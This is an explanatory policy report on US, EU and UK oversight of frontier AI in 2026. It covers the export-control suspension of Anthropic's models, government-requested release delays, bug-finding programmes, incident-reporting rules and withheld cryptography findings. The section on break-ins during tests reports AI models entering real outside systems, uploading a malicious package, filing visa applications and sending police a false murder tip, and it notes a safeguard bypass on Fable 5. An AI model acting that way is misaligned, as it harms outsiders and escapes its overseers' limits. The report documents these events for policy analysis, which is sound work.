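Companies have good reasons not to reveal how they train and use their models, since a competitor could save months by learning which methods work. Confidential reports solve much of this problem, and regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle commercial secrets. ARI's blueprint would also exempt the reports from freedom of information requests. The public would then have to trust officials to notice a problem and act on it, so the blueprint also requires public summaries on safety, testing and oversight, where companies have fewer commercial secrets to lose.

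Security is a more difficult objection. A government file describing the most capable unreleased models, and how their developers guard them, would attract foreign spies. Regulators can reduce the risk by collecting only a few figures and inspecting detailed records at the company. They also have to consider the companies' own security. Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages protection that slows the work, such as keeping a model on computers with no internet connection. Rules on internal deployment could require every leading developer to adopt such protection, so that a careful company would not fall behind by doing so.

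Many researchers worry that regulators would police experiments. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) explains that researchers may count as providers under European law and must work out whether the law covers their models. Engineers at a frontier company may make dozens of variants of a model and discard most within days. Requiring a report on each variant would waste time and could delay safety research, which often needs models without the usual safeguards.

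Kwon and Casper suggest basing the rules on how a company uses a model. The rules could apply once the company relies on the model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. These criteria match the danger well, but officials would depend on the company's description of its own use. A threshold based on the total computing used to run the model would be easier to check, though it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The reduced-safeguards criterion would also cover much safety research, so a regulator would do better to combine it with one of the other two. A company that let a helpful-only model rewrite its training software would then have to report it, but a student probing the same model on an isolated computer would not.

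## Government power to delay, restrict or block a release

The review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, but the government can use other laws. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two models that were already on sale.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday 9 June. American officials, AISI and private testers had already spent thousands of hours together attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In a Reuters report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a person close to the company said the government had approved the release.

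The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of those safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays his account, which presents the export order as a reluctant last resort. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that officials had asked the company to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

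At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

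Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

The company obeyed but called the order disproportionate. It said the bypass had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. No developer can currently make safeguards that nobody will ever bypass, so applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

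Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so a Chinese intelligence officer did not need Fable 5 for that task. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are strong evidence that this particular bypass added little danger. Officials may have worried more about what else the method could unlock. Anthropic found no sign that the method gave access to the hacking skills that set Mythos 5 apart.

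### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

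In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on standards for current and future releases
- to tell the government about malicious activity

He kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

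Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company promised officials more early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government tests. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

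### How export law reaches a model on a server

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export control system. It can privately tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect without public consultation. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

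US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This "deemed export" rule applies to a company's foreign staff, but not to permanent residents. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opened a file of controlled model weights in San Francisco, that would count as an export to India.

Customers are a harder case because they never receive the model. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might be trying to control:

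- **The weights.** These fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.
- **The model's answers.** An answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter targeted the models and did not mention individual answers.
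- **Access to the running model.** Lutnick restricted this, and here the legal basis is weakest.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The opinions were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

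The government could reply that a foreign company with access can distil the model by training its own model on the answers. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute, since it has complained about Chinese laboratories doing that. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A determined engineer can partly recover a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed export rule excludes that version. The comparison helps Anthropic, though a court might decide that distillation is a more practical way to copy a product than reverse engineering.

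Lawyers also question the order's breadth. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order also covered Canadians and Britons. Loveless gives the case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The argument is that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if officials think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, it is prudent to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. That is a reasonable defence of the first few days, but it is less convincing after two weeks, when officials had had time to examine the evidence.

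On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking for his evidence, his criteria for restoring access and the name of the person who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether he had skipped a consultation that the law requires before a technology is treated as "emerging".

No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the usual rules on court review of government agencies, so a company bringing a future challenge would mainly have to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

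### What the government asked of OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned release. In late June two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

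The limited release began on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the first users as trusted partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each of about 20 companies, and that OpenAI had not expected this. A remark by Sam Altman supports Axios' account. According to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*, he said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers".

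CAISI then carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

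The restrictions divided Trump's allies. Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) he warned that limiting access to the best American models risked undermining the president's strategy for winning the AI race.

### Later delays

OpenAI held back its next major model, Astra, on its own initiative. In early August it said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from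 3 September and limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

Later that month OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures catch up. The White House made another request in September, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That request did not concern public release. No government order to delay a release has come to light since July.

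### Did voluntary review become compulsory?

Anthropic had to cooperate between 12 and 30 June, because refusing would have been a crime. Its cooperation since then is harder to classify as compulsory or voluntary. The company had already let officials test its models for nearly two years, and much of what it promised on 30 June extended that work. But it made those promises while the government was blocking its best products, and Lutnick can restore the block if the company breaks them. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the threat of another shutdown could have cost it a great deal.

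OpenAI received a request and could legally have refused it. But if Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic also received a request first and got the order after refusing. The law firm Spencer Fane concludes that the Anthropic case made the voluntary system "coercive in practice", but the firm was not neutral, because it represented a company that sued over the order.

The evidence since July suggests that the government has not set up a general approval requirement. OpenAI chose to delay Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, and officials presented the Astra decision as the company's own. But the government has shown that it can quickly block a particular model when it wants to, and developers have to plan for that possibility.

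The lack of published criteria also makes it easier to suspect unequal treatment. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The government may have had sound security reasons, but it cannot easily show that its dispute with Anthropic did not influence the decision.

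### Other ways to stop a model

European law, two American proposals and a recent lawsuit would each put the decision in different hands.

| Power | Who decides | On what proof | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order against Anthropic | Commerce Secretary | His finding that military intelligence users might get the models | Within hours | No appeal in the letters, and limited court review |
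| Request to OpenAI | The company, under pressure from the White House | None specified | At once, for 13 days | No order to appeal against |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | That the step is "necessary and appropriate" | No deadline | EU courts |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | That the developer did not cooperate with testing | Before deployment | Federal courts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, when the government asks | An imminent catastrophic risk | Depends on the court | Presumably a higher court |
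| Public Citizen's lawsuit | A judge in San Francisco | That the companies broke California's business law | Probably years, unless the judge orders an early halt | A higher court |

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern". The Act does not repeat that condition for a withdrawal, so the Commission may need less evidence for the harsher step, though a court would expect the withdrawal to be proportionate. The AI Office can talk to the developer before the Commission makes a request, and if the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine.

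The European power is slower and fairer than Lutnick's, since the company can see the rules and challenge the decision. It also has a narrower reach, because a company could withdraw a model in Europe and keep selling it elsewhere, whereas the American order shut off Fable 5 worldwide.

### Bills in Congress

The bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a testing programme in the Energy Department that developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join. A developer that refused to cooperate would face a ban on deployment and a fine of at least $1 million a day.

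The bill makes evaluation compulsory but sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly in the tests. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which could then decide whether to require approval.

Anthropic's proposed bill would let the government block a model only with a court's permission, which would require officials to show that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main frontier bill already before Congress. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise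 enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

The draft requires more proof than Dario Amodei had suggested in June. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, published days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei said the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found to present "unacceptable risks". A risk can be unacceptable without being imminent. Officials would struggle to show before release that a catastrophe was imminent, because someone would still have to get the model and misuse it. The evidence against Fable 5 would almost certainly have fallen short. However, a demanding standard makes the law more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge.

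None of these proposals is close to taking effect. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

### How much proof to ask for

The right standard of proof depends on how long the government wants to stop a model. A pause is worth its cost if

chance of harm > cost of the pause ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose a two-week pause costs $300 million and gives the company time to fix a flaw that could otherwise cause $100 billion of damage. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 0.3%. A year-long ban that costs $20 billion and prevents the same damage is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%. Officials could reasonably order the short pause on evidence far too weak to justify the ban.

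This suggests a compromise between Lutnick's power and Anthropic's draft. Officials could stop a model for a few days on limited evidence, but would have to convince a judge to keep it off the market for longer. Similarly, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days without any judge reviewing them. A time limit would reduce the damage from abuse of the power but not prevent it, since even a few days' delay can hurt a company that is about to launch a model.

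### The lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which none of these officials could do. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

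Companies that have warned that their products might threaten humanity cannot easily call the plaintiffs' fears absurd. But a warning about future models does not prove that training a model today is an unfair business practice. The plaintiffs must also show that they are entitled to sue, because California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. A judge may hesitate to decide the future of an industry under a law normally used against practices such as misleading advertising.

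If the plaintiffs won, the order would affect models still in training, which most of the other powers in this section do not cover. But it would bind only the companies being sued, so a competitor in China or a new American start-up could continue.

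## Early access for defenders and reports of incidents and dangerous findings

Project Glasswing was meant to give software makers time to fix their products before attackers got an equally capable model. In the weeks before a release, developers also learn things that outsiders need to know. For example, their model may have broken into someone else's computers during a test or discovered something that would be dangerous to publish.

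### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in April 2026. The organisations used the model to search their own code and had more than 10,000 findings by early June, when Anthropic expanded the programme.

The first partners had access at least nine weeks before the public, since Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and even then filtered requests about hacking. The partners' lead over attackers may have been shorter, because other developers soon had models with similar skill.

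Repairing the flaws took much longer than finding them. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, has followed Anthropic's public ledger of findings. The September figures below come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

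| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| In the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger and recorded 15 repairs. Some repairs are probably missing, because a partner can fix its own product without telling anyone. But even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be less than 6% of the findings.

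Part of the problem is labour, because somebody has to read and check each report, then write and test a repair. If checking each report takes two hours, 38,000 reports would keep about 40 people busy for a year, not counting the time needed for repairs.

Much of this work falls on the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reviewed 34 of the published reports and decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are genuine, and at that rate the maintainers would have rejected about two. They may use a stricter definition, and curl is only one project, but the gap is a good reason for someone other than the developer to check the success rate.

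VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 Anthropic findings that have entries in the public catalogue of known flaws. This could mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, or that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers.

The organisations left out had different needs. A hospital runs software it cannot rewrite, so it needs prompt notice of urgent updates more than it needs the model. A small software maker has code to repair but may not be important enough to be chosen as a partner. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme and created three tiers of access. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* welcomed the faster discovery of flaws but thought repair was still the real bottleneck.

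### Choosing trusted partners

Officials have published no criteria for choosing the trusted partners in Executive Order 14409. The lists in June ranged from about 20 companies for GPT-5.6 to more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5.

Keeping the lists of partners short reduces the risk of intrusion. If each partner has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in through a stolen account, the chance of at least one intrusion is 18% with 20 partners and 63% with 100. An intrusion is less serious than a leak of the weights because the developer can close the stolen account, but an intruder might find a valuable flaw within hours.

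Glasswing suggests a criterion that officials could easily publish, which is whether an organisation has enough people to fix the flaws it is told about. A partner that receives 500 findings and fixes five has gained little and has 495 open flaws to keep secret. Companies currently choose partners from their own customer lists, so OpenAI could overlook a water company that buys its AI from Google.

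If every developer sent its findings to the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, staff could merge duplicates and tell maintainers what to repair first. Someone would still have to write the repairs. The clearinghouse would also hold a long list of unrepaired flaws, which foreign intelligence agencies would want and American ones might want too. The United States already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether an agency tells a software maker about a flaw or keeps it secret for intelligence work. Developers may share more if the government promises to pass every flaw sent to the clearinghouse on to the people who can fix it.

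### Break-ins during company tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These were separate from the incident in AISI's tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

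In a September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that these disclosures often came weeks or months after the events. In some cases, companies disclosed an incident only after independent researchers had found it. Until then, victims could not look for damage unless they had noticed the intrusion themselves.

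Another case became public in October. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 applications for temporary American visas through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. An official said the department had processed none of them and nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department about the applications on 8 October.

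### "Not optional"

The next day the White House's Super Intelligence Force issued a statement on the incidents. President Trump, who prefers to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", had announced the task force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the cybersecurity agency CISA had no visible role.

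The task force's leaders wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this "notification and remediation process is not optional". They named no penalty for a company that fails to disclose an incident and did not explain how they would enforce the rule. The full statement appears in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

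They cited no statute either, but referred to national security and the voluntary accord of September. The task force then held its first official meeting on 15 October, where members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They adopted a charter there that gives them 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of the vice chairs, is to build the reporting system.

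The government would therefore find it hard to punish a company just for ignoring the demand, but it has other ways to press companies, as the June export order showed. Anthropic has a more specific reason to comply, because the controls could return if it breaks its promise to report malicious activity. Another of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving the public. It might bring such a case against a developer that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one.

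### Deadlines in Europe, California and New York

The European and state rules have a clearer legal basis and set deadlines. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice specifies how many days that means.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
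| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| White House statement | "Immediately" | Not specified, though Anthropic told the task force |

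Under each of the three laws, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. If Anthropic discovered the visa applications on 25 September, New York's deadline would have been 28 September and California's 10 October, so a report on 8 October would have met only California's. Neither deadline would have shortened the months between the first application in May and its discovery, because a company has to monitor its models better to discover incidents sooner.

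Neither state law would cover those applications. California requires a report if stolen weights or a loss of control over a model cause death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk leads to harm. It also requires one if a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's list is very similar. Most of the 2026 break-ins probably fall outside both lists because nobody was hurt. Europe's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit them better, though companies and the AI Office could disagree about which breaches are serious.

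Under the White House rule, by contrast, an "incident" could be anything from a break-in to a chatbot's wrong answer, so a cautious company might report thousands of trivial events and a less cautious one almost nothing. A sensible definition would cover any case in which a model gained access to an outside system without permission or impersonated someone to an outsider, even if it did no damage. Near misses are useful because they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

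### Legal protection for those who report

A company that admits its model broke into someone's network gives the victim evidence for a lawsuit. It may therefore want its lawyers to investigate first, which takes time.

The task force took up part of this problem on 12 November, when it discussed ways to let providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Constantin does not mention a similar protection for AI developers, but Michael described progress on national standards for how they report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The administration announced no change in anyone's liability.

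The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some surveillance laws when they monitor their networks and share information about threats. It was due to expire in December 2026.

American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could waive fines for developers that report promptly while leaving them liable to their victims, so that a company could not avoid paying for damage by reporting it.

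### The weaknesses in cryptography

Some findings are dangerous even if the company never releases the model that produced them. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. AI models have become very good at mathematics.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

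The public had learned of the discoveries three days earlier. In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand a future quantum computer. The two companies say the post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

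Anthropic had handled another finding differently. On 30 November it published research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the government. Anthropic thought the work lowered long-term confidence in some lattice methods but had no practical consequences for current systems. Outside cryptographers have since agreed that it does not threaten cryptography in use, so publication let others check the work at little risk.

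The two announcements came within days of each other, and many people confused them. Johnson (2026) calls the process "messy and confusing" in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

### Why this is harder than an ordinary software flaw

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program customarily tell its maker privately and allow time to release a fix, often 90 days, before publishing the details. The deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the report. This custom works less well for a weakness in an algorithm.

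| | Flaw in a program | Weakness in a widely used algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Usually one software maker, then its users | Everyone whose products use the algorithm |
| The repair | An update | A different algorithm, which can take years to introduce |
| Old messages | Usually safe unless someone has already broken in | Readable later if an attacker has kept a copy |
| What the repair gives away | Attackers can compare the old and new code | Advice on what to replace hints at what is weak |

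Nobody could privately warn everyone who uses a popular algorithm, and a 90-day deadline would expire long before most of them had replaced it. Withholding the method is therefore easier to defend for an algorithm than for a flaw in one program. If the companies published a practical attack now, criminals could use it against everyone who had not yet switched.

But the discovery may not stay secret. Researchers at two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, though perhaps not the same ones, and other laboratories will probably find something too. The government's own advice also gives clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA wanted removed and inferred that the secret discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web.

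*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects this guess and others. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that a common elliptic curve was "broken", though cryptographers use that word even for weaknesses that may not be practical to exploit. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a government briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves had a problem. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. These clues can help an attacker decide where to look, but they are not enough for an ordinary company to know what to fix first.

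### What others need to know to prepare

An organisation can plan its switch with a simple rule, which cryptographers credit to Michele Mosca. It is already too late to protect some of its data if

years the data must stay secret + years the switch will take > years until someone can break the encryption

Suppose an insurer has to keep medical records secret for ten years and needs three years to change its systems. Its current encryption must then hold for 13 years, because spies can copy traffic on the last day before the switch and decrypt it later. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted information for this purpose. Digital signatures, which prove that a software update is genuine, usually need to hold only for the three years until the switch.

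The insurer can estimate the first two numbers. The third depends on findings that the companies and the government are keeping secret, so the insurer has to guess it from what better-informed organisations do. An executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect the secrecy of data on their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish the switch. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They may have chosen that date partly to reassure customers, but it is stronger evidence than the statement's careful wording.

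Companies that plan to replace all their old algorithms can manage without knowing which one is weak. The information matters more to companies that can't switch for years and need a stopgap. The NSA suggests that larger versions of existing algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, may work in the meantime. Such a company would want to know whether a larger elliptic curve would also work, and whether to replace its signatures or its encryption first.

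Withholding the details of dangerous findings also has drawbacks. Soghoian fears that companies will rush to upgrade and break important systems because they have had no time to test the changes. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms in its 3 December statement and, as Soghoian reads it, did not address the secret findings.

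The best compromise is probably to keep the method secret and name the affected algorithms once the most important systems have switched, or sooner if outsiders work out the answer. The companies and the government could already say how much easier the weaknesses make an attack, for example whether an attack that was impossible is now possible but very expensive. That would help the insurer with its third number without explaining how the attack works.

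### A first look for the NSA

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses voluntarily, but the NSA may want to make such reports compulsory. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, describes proposals that would give the agency a first look at any significant AI finding in code-breaking. People at AI companies would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the companies would have to limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

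Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to the same sources. Sam Altman of OpenAI says the government should decide who sees such work and when. A state has good reason to want early warning of an attack on its communications, and a finding that spreads through a company of thousands will not stay secret for long.

Critics think the restrictions would mostly slow the defenders. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. One source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates China's models are only 90 days behind. If both figures are right and apply to cryptography, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead. The companies also employ many foreign experts, who could lose access to their own research if the government classified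 it.

Giving the government a first look is easier to justify than halting research, since a company can report a finding and carry on. The larger concern is which agency gets that look, because the NSA also breaks foreign codes and may see some value in a weakness that everyone else wants repaired. Soghoian proposes that NIST speak for the government, and that the government also brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. The cryptographers could say whether the official reassurances are accurate without revealing the details of an attack, and they would be more credible because they do not work for the NSA or the companies.

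## Access and information shared between governments

American agencies can ask to see a dangerous model or finding first because most of the companies that produce them are American. Other governments have few such companies to ask, but their countries face the same dangers. In late November 2026, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), though the investigation was still under way. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

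Domestic law does little about models that companies build abroad. A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, but a company in California could still develop it. A government in Britain's position depends on early access to foreign models, what other governments choose to tell it, and any common rules it can negotiate.

### The request to hold models back from Britain

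The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had better access than most. It tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 and helped to attack the safeguards of Fable 5 before that model's launch in June. At the start of September, however, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that only American organisations vetted the model. METR, a private non-profit, had ten business days with it. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that week. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

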